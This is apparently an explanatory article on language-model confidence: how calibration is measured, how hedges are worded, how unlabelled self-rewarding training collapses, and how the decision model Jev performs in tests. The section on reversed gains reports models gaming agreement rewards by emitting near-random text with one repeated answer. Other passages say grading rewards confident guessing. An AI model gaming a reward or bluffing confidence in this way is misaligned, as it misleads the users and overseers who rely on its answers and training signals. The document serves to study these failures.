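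That 72% does not by itself measure calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated system makes some confident mistakes. But the audit also found that agents stating 90–100% confidence were right far less often than that. A user who checked only the answers with low stated confidence would miss most of such an agent's mistakes.

Some of this overconfidence is easy to correct. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a small forecasting model was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. A second score, computed from the model's internal activity, ranked the forecasts about equally well (both had an AUROC of about 0.76) but had half the calibration error. The stated numbers ranked the forecasts reasonably well, so the main problem was that they were too high.

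*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports expected calibration errors of 0.16–0.27 for the stated confidence of four models. Isotonic regression reduced these to 0.005–0.032. This method replaces each stated confidence level with the accuracy measured on labelled examples, and never gives a higher stated level a lower adjusted score.

All these tests asked for a number, so they don't show how often current chatbots hedge when nobody asks.

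### Choosing how to express doubt

Numbers are precise, and developers can check and recalibrate them, but people disagree about what they mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about designs that displayed a confidence percentage. Some took the number as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

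Words feel more natural than numbers, but they are vaguer. In the Marvin experiments, people varied widely in how they treated phrases between certainty and doubt. Words also give a system only a few levels of confidence to express. Stated numbers can have the same problem, because models tend to repeat a few round ones, leaving many answers tied.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) recommends averaging the possible numbers, weighted by their token probabilities. If the model gives "90" a probability of 0.6, "80" a probability of 0.3 and "70" a probability of 0.1, the score becomes 85. This breaks many ties without extra computation, but it requires access to token probabilities.

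The exact phrase can also matter. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and could also use any other source. In one group, half the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...". The last group saw no hedges.

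First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. The effects of impersonal hedges were in the same direction but weaker and not statistically significant, which doesn't prove that impersonal hedges have no effect. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* now suggests first-person hedges but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with actual users. One possible drawback is that "I'm not sure" makes software seem more human, which might increase trust in its other answers.

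The wording of an explanation can also be matched to the model's measured confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used a rule with two cut-offs, θ₁ and θ₂. The explanation begins with "I am not sure" if the model's confidence is at or below θ₁, "I am somewhat sure" if it is between the two, and "I am sure" if it is above θ₂. They applied the rule to the data from their second experiment by keeping only the cases in which participants had seen the phrase the rule would have chosen. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a system that consistently followed the rule, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last. The method also requires two requests to the model for each answer, one to obtain the confidence and one to write the explanation.

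These signals may have only a small effect in ordinary use. Warren and colleagues tested several, including labels, percentages, cautious wording and links to sources, on 5,151 people. The signals changed people's first impressions slightly, but the differences disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever signal they saw. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, most said they checked answers at least sometimes, usually by searching elsewhere or opening sources rather than by looking at the system's stated confidence.

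### When showing uncertainty improves decisions

A warning can improve a decision only if the reader has a better option than accepting the answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 70 answers confidently, and 63 of them are right. It hedges the other 30, and 15 of them are right, for a total of 78. A reader who checks the hedged answers and gets 80% of them right ends up with 63 + 24 = 87 correct answers. A reader who can only replace the hedged answers with guesses, and is right 35% of the time, ends up with 63 + 10.5, or about 74, which is fewer than the 78 they would have had by ignoring the hedges.

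This helps explain why the experiments disagree. Kim's participants could search for the answer, and the AI was right only half the time, so almost any reason to look elsewhere was useful. The hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers and still improved participants' accuracy. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, random hedges might have wasted effort or led people to reject good answers.

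On the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers' participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped them recognise likely mistakes but did not make their answers more accurate. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning might still have been useful if they could have asked an expert or put off the decision.

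Warnings can also lead people to reject correct answers. In a study that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but increased these rejections. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, as with an operator's choice of threshold.

*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should judge uncertainty methods by the decisions people make with them. It recommends comparing people who receive a model's advice with an uncertainty estimate, people who receive the advice alone, and people who receive no advice. Without the last two groups, researchers can't tell whether the uncertainty estimate helped, or whether people would have been better off without the model.

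A review of 40 uncertainty methods for language models, all intended to help users, found that few papers in the field included studies of people. Most of the papers reported measures such as calibration error on simple question-answering tests. Of the 22 tests that at least two papers used, 15 were multiple-choice, only two combined a realistic task with questions that people find difficult, and none involved high-stakes decisions. Only 10 of the 19 methods that needed training data were tested under a distribution shift.

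Better calibration doesn't always lead to better joint decisions. Devic and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people did better with deliberately miscalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. People may give advice too little weight, so exaggerating the model's confidence would bring them closer to the right balance. But Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the experiment did not follow trust over time. Exaggerated scores would also lead to more mistakes made with high confidence, which damaged trust in the betting game.

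Studies with people are slow and expensive, while automatic tests let researchers compare many methods quickly. Devic and colleagues argue that deploying a tool that loses its users' trust can cost more than the studies. In their example, a hospital system for detecting sepsis performed poorly, and doctors and nurses then tried to keep it out of their decisions. Automatic measures are still well suited to systems that apply a threshold without anyone reading the confidence estimate. For systems that leave the decision to a person, Devic and colleagues want researchers to test whether lower calibration error predicts better decisions.

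## Training a model on its own confidence

Confidence scores can also determine which examples a model learns from. In self-training, a classifier labels a large set of unlabelled texts, and developers train the next version on the labels with the highest confidence scores. This needs little human labelling and often works, but it doesn't remove confident mistakes. Suppose a moderation classifier labels 1,000 new posts with confidence above a threshold of 0.95, and 100 of those labels are wrong, mostly because it labelled harmless posts in one dialect as abusive. Training on these labels strengthens the link the model has learned between that dialect and abuse. The next version will give similar posts higher scores, so more of them will pass the threshold in the next round.

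A related method, entropy minimisation, trains a classifier to give its top label an even higher probability. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is zero when one option has all the probability. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found that when image classifiers were trained this way, their accuracy rose over the first few steps but fell after many. In 2025 several groups tried the same idea on language models.

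### Rewards that need no answer key

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, software gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. This procedure requires correct answers, which can be unknown or expensive to obtain. The 2025 methods keep this procedure but compute the reward from the model's own output. In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₜ is the set of probabilities the model gives to every possible token at position t.

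- Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards "self-certainty": r = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ). U gives every token the same probability, and KL measures how far pₜ is from U. The reward is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model concentrates on a few.
- Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used negative entropy: r = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v), where v runs over all tokens. They called the method RENT.
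- Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used agreement with the majority: r = 1 if an answer matches the most common answer among the samples, and r = 0 otherwise. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

None of these formulas depends on the correct answer. For example, if a model choosing between two tokens shifts its probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.99 and 0.01, its entropy reward rises from −0.33 to −0.06, whichever token is right.

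All three papers reported large gains:

| Reward | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 79.2% |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% |
| Entropy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 (competition maths) | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Entropy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 11.0% | 27.0% |
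| Majority | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Majority | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Intuitor nearly matched ordinary training with correct answers, which raised the same model's GSM8K score to 82.6%. Intuitor did better on programming, where the model scored 8.5% after training on maths answers. Some of the gains came from better formatting, since a right answer in the wrong format gets no credit on these tests. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that a reward for correct formatting alone raised the AIME score from 11.0% to 15.6%, as did random rewards. That increase would account for less than a third of RENT's gain, though AIME 2024 has only 30 questions.

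### How a 60% answer becomes a 100% answer

The effect of these rewards depends largely on which answer the model already gives most often. Suppose a model answers one question many times, giving a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. The majority reward is 1 for the wrong answer and 0 for the right one.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens next. Their team includes several of the TTRL researchers. If p is the majority answer's current share, a round of training pushes it towards

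p_new = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. In other words, each full round multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2 (β of about 1.44), the odds of the wrong answer go from 1.5 to 3, 6, 12 and so on:

| Full rounds of training | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
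| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Real training moves only part of the way at each step, so it takes more steps to reach the same result. Confidence, measured by agreement between samples, rises towards 100% while accuracy falls towards zero. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have deferred this question before training, but after three rounds it would give the wrong answer instead of deferring.

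If the right answer starts at 60%, the same arithmetic raises it to 98% in five rounds. The reward therefore helps a model that is usually right but inconsistent. He et al. show that certainty and entropy rewards also amplify the model's initial preferences. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the majority answer is less reliable on complex problems, where it may reflect a systematic error.

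Even when training improves accuracy, it can make the confidence score useless. For example, suppose that on 70 of 100 questions, 70% of a model's sampled answers are right, and on the other 30, 60% give the same wrong answer and 40% are right. A single sampled answer is right 61% of the time on average. If training pushes every majority to 100%, accuracy rises to 70%. Before training, an agreement threshold of 0.65 perfectly separated the questions with a right majority answer from those with a wrong one, but after training all 100 questions have a score of 1.

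The calculation assumes the majority stays the same. With eight samples from the original 60/40 split, the right answer would win the vote outright about 17% of the time, so training could occasionally move toward it by chance. With 64 samples, the number TTRL used for voting, the chance is about 4%.

It also treats each question separately, while in practice training on one question affects others. He et al. trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Yet when they trained it on problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. This transfer may help explain why TTRL could beat the original model's majority-vote accuracy.

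Zuo and colleagues have another explanation for TTRL's success on hard questions, which they call "lucky hits". At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were the same as they would have been with the correct answers. The model's wrong answers varied so much that few matched the majority, and most of them rightly got 0. But when the majority is wrong, the reward still pushes the model the wrong way on that question, because every answer that gets a 1 is wrong and every right answer gets a 0.

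### Gains that reverse

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, kept training for longer. They used the self-certainty reward on the same 7,500 maths problems as Zhao and colleagues, and one of the same models, Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy on MATH500 changed as follows:

| Training steps | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
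| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

The base model improved for 20 training steps but ended up worse than it started. The Instruct version, already trained to follow instructions, declined from the beginning. The maths model kept improving, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its stronger knowledge of the subject. Entropy rewards also did better in some cases, and Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% over 80 steps with one of them.

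Most of the basic model's early gain came from better formatting. In the first 20 steps, correct answers in the right format rose from 260 to 288, while correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289. By step 40, that total had fallen to 261. The paper's text gives 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261. This differs from the RENT result, where the formatting reward alone achieved less.

Zhang and colleagues think the model first becomes less hesitant and then too hasty. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" became rarer during training, by more than a third in Qwen3-1.7B. In one example, before this training, that model found the right answer to an algebra problem, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training with an entropy reward, it gave the right answer in a short response. After 80 steps, it added up the x terms incorrectly and answered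 −5x + 3 without checking.

Majority rewards can fail more severely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on about 17,400 problems. Its accuracy on other tests at first rose about as fast as when the reward was based on correct answers, but it peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed. By then the model was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question, which earned the maximum reward because its answers always agreed.

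*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from science questions. One problem asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the model's working reached the right amount, 68.4 g, but its final answer was 0. It also answered 0 to an unrelated problem about a spinning wheel, after working out the correct formula. Both answers got full reward because all the sampled answers to each problem agreed.

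He et al. tested five rewards based on certainty or agreement, tuning each one separately. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Entropy rewards led to repetitive text. With majority voting, agreement kept rising as accuracy fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

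The damage can also spread to other subjects. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapsed on maths under certainty or entropy rewards also got worse at programming and general knowledge. Models that collapsed under majority voting did about as well in those subjects as before, possibly because they had learned to insert a wrong final answer while their reasoning stayed largely intact.

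### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest safeguard is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to find when performance peaks, so the method still needs some correct answers. Training on fewer questions also helps. In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. The smaller sets changed the model less overall. This fits the good results of TTRL, which trains on small test sets.

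*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another safeguard, which monitors the votes on each question. It tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, and intervenes when the right answer seems to be disappearing. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such safeguards reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

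An outside check can break this dependence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses software tools to check answers, which can stop a popular wrong answer from winning the vote. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. In a study by He and colleagues, models judged their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, where checking only means working out whether an expression equals the target. The models kept improving without collapsing, though a small base model succeeded with only one of two prompts. It is harder to see what could serve as an outside check on a disputed moderation decision.

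### Rewarding accurate confidence

If correct answers are available, developers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and used the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. They called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

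Let p be the probability that the answer is right, which one can think of as the share of right answers among questions that the model can't tell apart. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p, so its average is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the model gets the highest reward by stating the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also gains by choosing the most likely answer.

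For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if the model outputs a confidence of 60%, and 0.20 if it outputs 100%. An answer with a 40% chance gets at most 0.16 on average. Under the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the 60% answer averages 0.60 whatever confidence the model outputs, so always outputting 100% carries no penalty.

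Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, causes a similar problem because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn −0.07 on average even if the model stated 60% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

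Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about short passages, and separately on maths problems. They had removed some of the relevant passages from HotpotQA so that many questions were hard to answer with certainty. They also tested an alternative that needs more compute, in which a second model learns to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other tests |
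|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Reward of 1 or 0 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Reward of 1 or 0, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Reward of 1 or 0 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Maths | Reward of 1 or 0, plus second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA was uninformative, with the same ECE and AUROC as a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence. Asking that model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number only reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt.

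The ordinary reward did not always make calibration worse, though. Before this training, the model had an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA, because it was just as overconfident and right less often. On other tests, the ordinary reward raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. With RLCR it was 0.21, which is still high. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. For maths, the second model was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

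Later work has extended the approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the correct label is known, because a developer can train directly on a proper scoring rule and avoid sampling noise. Reinforcement learning is more useful when only the result of the chosen action is visible. For instance, a company that sends a customer's message to the wrong department learns that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right. The same paper notes that the vendor of Jev, a commercial decision model, has not published details of its "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions".

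### Grading that pays for guessing

Tests can encourage overconfidence in the same way as training rewards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep producing plausible falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. A right answer typically earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely used tests graded this way, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Human raters' preference for answers without hedges also encourages overconfidence.

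Kalai and colleagues think that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while the leading tests still reward guessing, so they want to change how those tests are scored. One option is to give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and to deduct k points for a wrong answer. As with the cost-based rule for thresholds, answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above k / (1 + k), which is 75% when k is 3.

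Damani and colleagues' results support the idea that scoring affects how models express confidence, and their paper cites work finding that training for reasoning often makes models worse at abstaining. Their remedy is to train models to state accurate probabilities, which lets each operator choose a threshold, whereas a fixed deduction favours models suited to one threshold. A hospital might want only answers with a confidence above 99%, while someone brainstorming might accept 30%. ConfidenceBench, the test of stated confidence described earlier, already scores models on their probabilities.

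Better grading would not eliminate false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well will sometimes make false statements even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues likewise trace some errors to the initial training on text, where a model may have no way to tell false statements from true ones.

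## Jev: a decision model sold with calibrated probabilities

A typed decision model answers a question by returning a probability for each answer the developer has listed in advance, and it writes no text. TypeSafe AI started a rush of such products when it released Jev in September 2026. Almeida's *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), the launch post by the company's founder, promises calibrated probabilities with every answer. Outside tests have since found that Jev's probabilities usually rank right answers above wrong ones, but their calibration varies with the data and how the developer puts the question.

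### What Jev returns

A developer sends Jev a "state", such as a customer's message, and one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, part of the product's documentation, lists three types of question:

- Choice picks one option from a list and returns a probability for every option.
- Score places the state on a scale with described levels. It returns a probability for each level and a score, which is the average level weighted by those probabilities.
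- Noul asks whether a statement is true and returns a single probability from 0 to 1.

Choice and Score also return a value called "confidence", which is easy to misread. According to Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, the documentation gives the formula

confidence = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1),

where K is the number of options and p the probability of the top one. The result is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the top option has all the probability. A top probability of 0.8 gives a confidence of 0.6 with two options and 0.78 with ten. To act only on answers with a stated 90% chance of being right, a developer would have to set the confidence threshold at 0.80 for two options and 0.89 for ten.

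Almeida writes that Jev can't hallucinate. This is true in the narrow sense that Jev can't return an answer that isn't on the list, but it can still pick the wrong one.

TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't check whether the reward is a proper scoring rule. The launch post explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a weaker property than calibration. A model that was right 60% of the time at 80% confidence and 70% of the time at 90% confidence would fit that description while being overconfident by 20 percentage points at both levels.

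The company recommends "confidence-gated routing", in which software acts on confident answers and sends the rest to a person or a larger model. It also advises developers to split a complicated judgment into narrow questions and combine the answers with their own formula. Such a formula uses the values of the probabilities as well as their order, so it depends more on calibration than a ranking does.

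Competitors followed within weeks. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API. The Decisions API runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna model and became generally available on 22 October (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). It has the same three types of question as Jev (Willison, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, 2026) and costs 10 cents per million input tokens, compared with 4.2 cents for Jev.

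### Calibration on 37 datasets

Deußer and colleagues ran the first large public test, sending Jev 346,009 requests from 37 datasets for less than $10. They wrote one question template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples and made no changes after that. They gave the same requests to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read off the probability of the token that stood for each option.

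The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.003 to 0.279. These are some of the results:

| Task | Jev's accuracy | Jev's ECE | Qwen's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a text's language | 99.6% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Routing requests to an assistant (151 options) | 89.5% | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Routing bank customers' questions (77 options) | 79.7% | 0.087 | 0.094 |
| Whether one text follows from another (hard examples) | 73.9% | 0.102 | 0.092 |
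| Sentiment of financial news | 73.0% | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| Emotion expressed in a short text | 58.5% | 0.279 | 0.249 |

The best figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that was right 99.6% of the time and always stated 100% would have an ECE of 0.004 on the same task. The worst figure may make Jev look slightly worse than it is. The emotion labels came from hashtags and are noisy, so some answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable. But if Jev was overconfident at every level on this task, its average confidence was about 86%, and that overconfidence is still a problem for an operator who has to match the labels, even if they are noisy.

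Across the 22 datasets that used Choice, Jev's ECE was 0.028 with all answers pooled, and the median ECE per dataset was also 0.028. The mean per dataset was 0.061 because calibration was much worse on a few datasets. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22, and its calibration tended to be worst where its accuracy was lowest. An operator who relies on the pooled figure would therefore tend to underestimate the calibration error on the tasks where Jev is least accurate.

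Qwen, a general-purpose model, was about as well calibrated as Jev. Its average ECE over the 33 datasets with a Choice or Noul question was 0.075, compared with 0.074 for Jev and 0.184 for Gemma. Jev did better than Qwen on pooled Choice answers (0.028 against 0.063), mainly because of large datasets in many languages. Since TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's size or training data, the comparison can't show how much Jev's special training contributed.

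The scores did work well for routing. When Deußer and colleagues kept only the higher-confidence half of the answers, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on the bank customers' questions and from 73.9% to 86.9% on the hard inference examples. On emotions it rose from 58.5% to 73.3%, so more than one in four of the retained answers was still wrong. Qwen's scores were similarly useful, and the same selection gave it an accuracy of 94.5% on the bank questions and 88.0% on inference.

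Jev's training data may have included some of these public questions. TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness, and Jev doesn't write out its working, yet it correctly answered 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions in the exam collection MMLU and 91.3% of the others. Both open models did worse on the calculation-heavy questions than on the others. Moving the right answers to different letters didn't lower Jev's accuracy, which rules out memorised positions but not memorised questions and answers. If the training data did include these questions, Jev's accuracy and calibration on such tests would be a poor guide to its performance on a company's own documents.

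### Good ranking, poor decisions at 0.5

One of the 37 datasets contains 116 messages, some of which are prompt injections, texts written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Jev was very good at ranking attacks above other messages, with an AUROC of 0.982. But when Deußer and colleagues counted a message as an attack if its probability was above 0.5, Jev caught only 50% of the attacks, with no false alarms. Its accuracy was 74.1%, which implies that it missed about 30 of about 60 attacks.

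AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to choose a threshold. Suppose harmless messages score between 0.01 and 0.15 and attacks between 0.20 and 0.90. Every attack ranks above every harmless message, so the AUROC is 1. A threshold of 0.5 would miss every attack that scores below it, while a threshold of 0.18 would catch every attack without flagging any harmless messages. Jev's scores for single yes-or-no questions were generally a little too low. Across eight datasets, it gave "yes" an average probability of 46.5%, but "yes" was the right answer 51.8% of the time.

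Jev instead overestimated the probability of "yes" when one request covered many labels, most of them rare. Its average probability of "yes" was 0.209, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it can't use the fact that a text rarely expresses more than one or two of 28 emotions.

The same thing happened with unfair terms in online contracts, where each request asked about eight types of clause. Deußer and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that are right) and recall R (the share of true cases caught):

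F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With a threshold of 0.5, Jev's micro-F1 for detecting unfair clauses was 0.499. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all clause types before computing F1. A system that catches every unfair clause but is right about only one in three of those it flags has an F1 of 0.5. Without changing Jev, the researchers then chose a separate threshold for each clause type using 1,000 training examples and applied these thresholds to the test set, which raised micro-F1 to 0.748.

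The median tuned threshold across the 28 emotion labels was 0.86, so these tasks needed a stricter threshold than the default. The prompt injections apparently needed a looser one, although Deußer and colleagues did not tune a threshold for them. No single change to the default would have worked for both. Saha nevertheless reports seeing people use 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

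Tuning the threshold cannot help where the ranking is poor. When Jev had to decide whether clauses from German consumer contracts were void under German law, its AUROC was 0.784 and its F1 was 0.204. The best threshold on the training examples was 0.5, so tuning changed nothing.

### Calibration for data the seller has not seen

Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, objects that no seller can promise calibration to every customer. A model is calibrated only with respect to a particular set of data. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive very different amounts of it. If they send Jev the same email with the same question, they get the same probability, and it can't be right for both.

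The size of the effect is easy to calculate when only the base rate (the share of cases that are positive) changes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 emails, half are spam, and Jev gives a score of 0.8 to 100 of the spam emails and 25 of the legitimate ones. Of the 125 emails with this score, 100 are spam, or 80%, so the score is calibrated.

A second company receives the same kinds of spam and the same kinds of legitimate email, but only 100 of its 1,000 emails are spam. Jev again gives 0.8 to a fifth of the spam (20 emails) and a twentieth of the legitimate email (45). Now only 20 of the 65 emails with this score are spam, or 31%. In general,

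new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

Here the old odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the new odds are 4/9, a probability of 0.31. A score of 0.2 should similarly become about 0.03. If the second company wants to block only emails that are at least 80% likely to be spam, it needs a threshold of about 0.97 on the original score.

Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it never moves a two-label probability across 0.5. Platt scaling can, with a slope of 1 and an offset of log(1/9), or about −2.2.

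Molas accepts that Jev is useful, particularly for developers with no training data, and proposes treating its outputs as scores that rank examples well. A change in the base rate alone doesn't change that ranking, because it adjusts every score by the same rule. A few hundred labelled examples from the company's own data can be enough to fit Platt scaling. However, a random sample of 300 emails from the second company would include only about 30 that are spam, so the fitted offset would be imprecise. In practice, the emails themselves also differ between companies, so the base-rate formula is not enough.

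Recalibration can increase calibration error. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) tested a later version, Jev 1.14, on questions about images. Temperature scaling, fitted on separate development data, raised its average ECE over 25 datasets from 0.026 to 0.063. The fitting did improve the measure it optimised, which depends on the probability given to the correct answers. That measure penalises near-certain mistakes very heavily, so a few of them may have led to a temperature that was too high for the other answers. A company should therefore check the ECE on labelled data that it did not use for fitting.

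The objection applies to every vendor of a ready-made classifier. A vendor can still truthfully report that a model was calibrated on named datasets, and a buyer can treat that as a reason to try it.

### Moving a threshold to another task

Companies may want to reuse a threshold as well as a model. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested such reuse with Jev and a similar model, Laya. The tasks were sorting news by topic, encyclopedia entries by category, short texts by emotion and questions by the type of answer they call for.

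The researchers wanted the models to reject a question when the right answer was not on the list. For each text, they made one list with the right label and a wrong one, then a second list that replaced the right label with another wrong one. They added the option "none" to both lists and rejected the question if the probability of "none" exceeded a threshold. On each task, they used 80 pairs of lists to find the threshold that rejected the most lists without the right label while rejecting at most 5% of those with it. They then applied that threshold to the other three tasks.

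Four tasks give 12 such transfers. For each model, false rejections exceeded 5% in six of them. The worst case the paper details was Jev's transfer from encyclopedia entries to emotions. On the entries, "none" rarely got more than a 6% probability when the right category was on the list, so 6% became the threshold. Emotions are harder to tell apart, and "none" exceeded 6% much more often. The threshold caught 92.2% of the lists with no right answer, but it also rejected 69.3% of the lists that had one.

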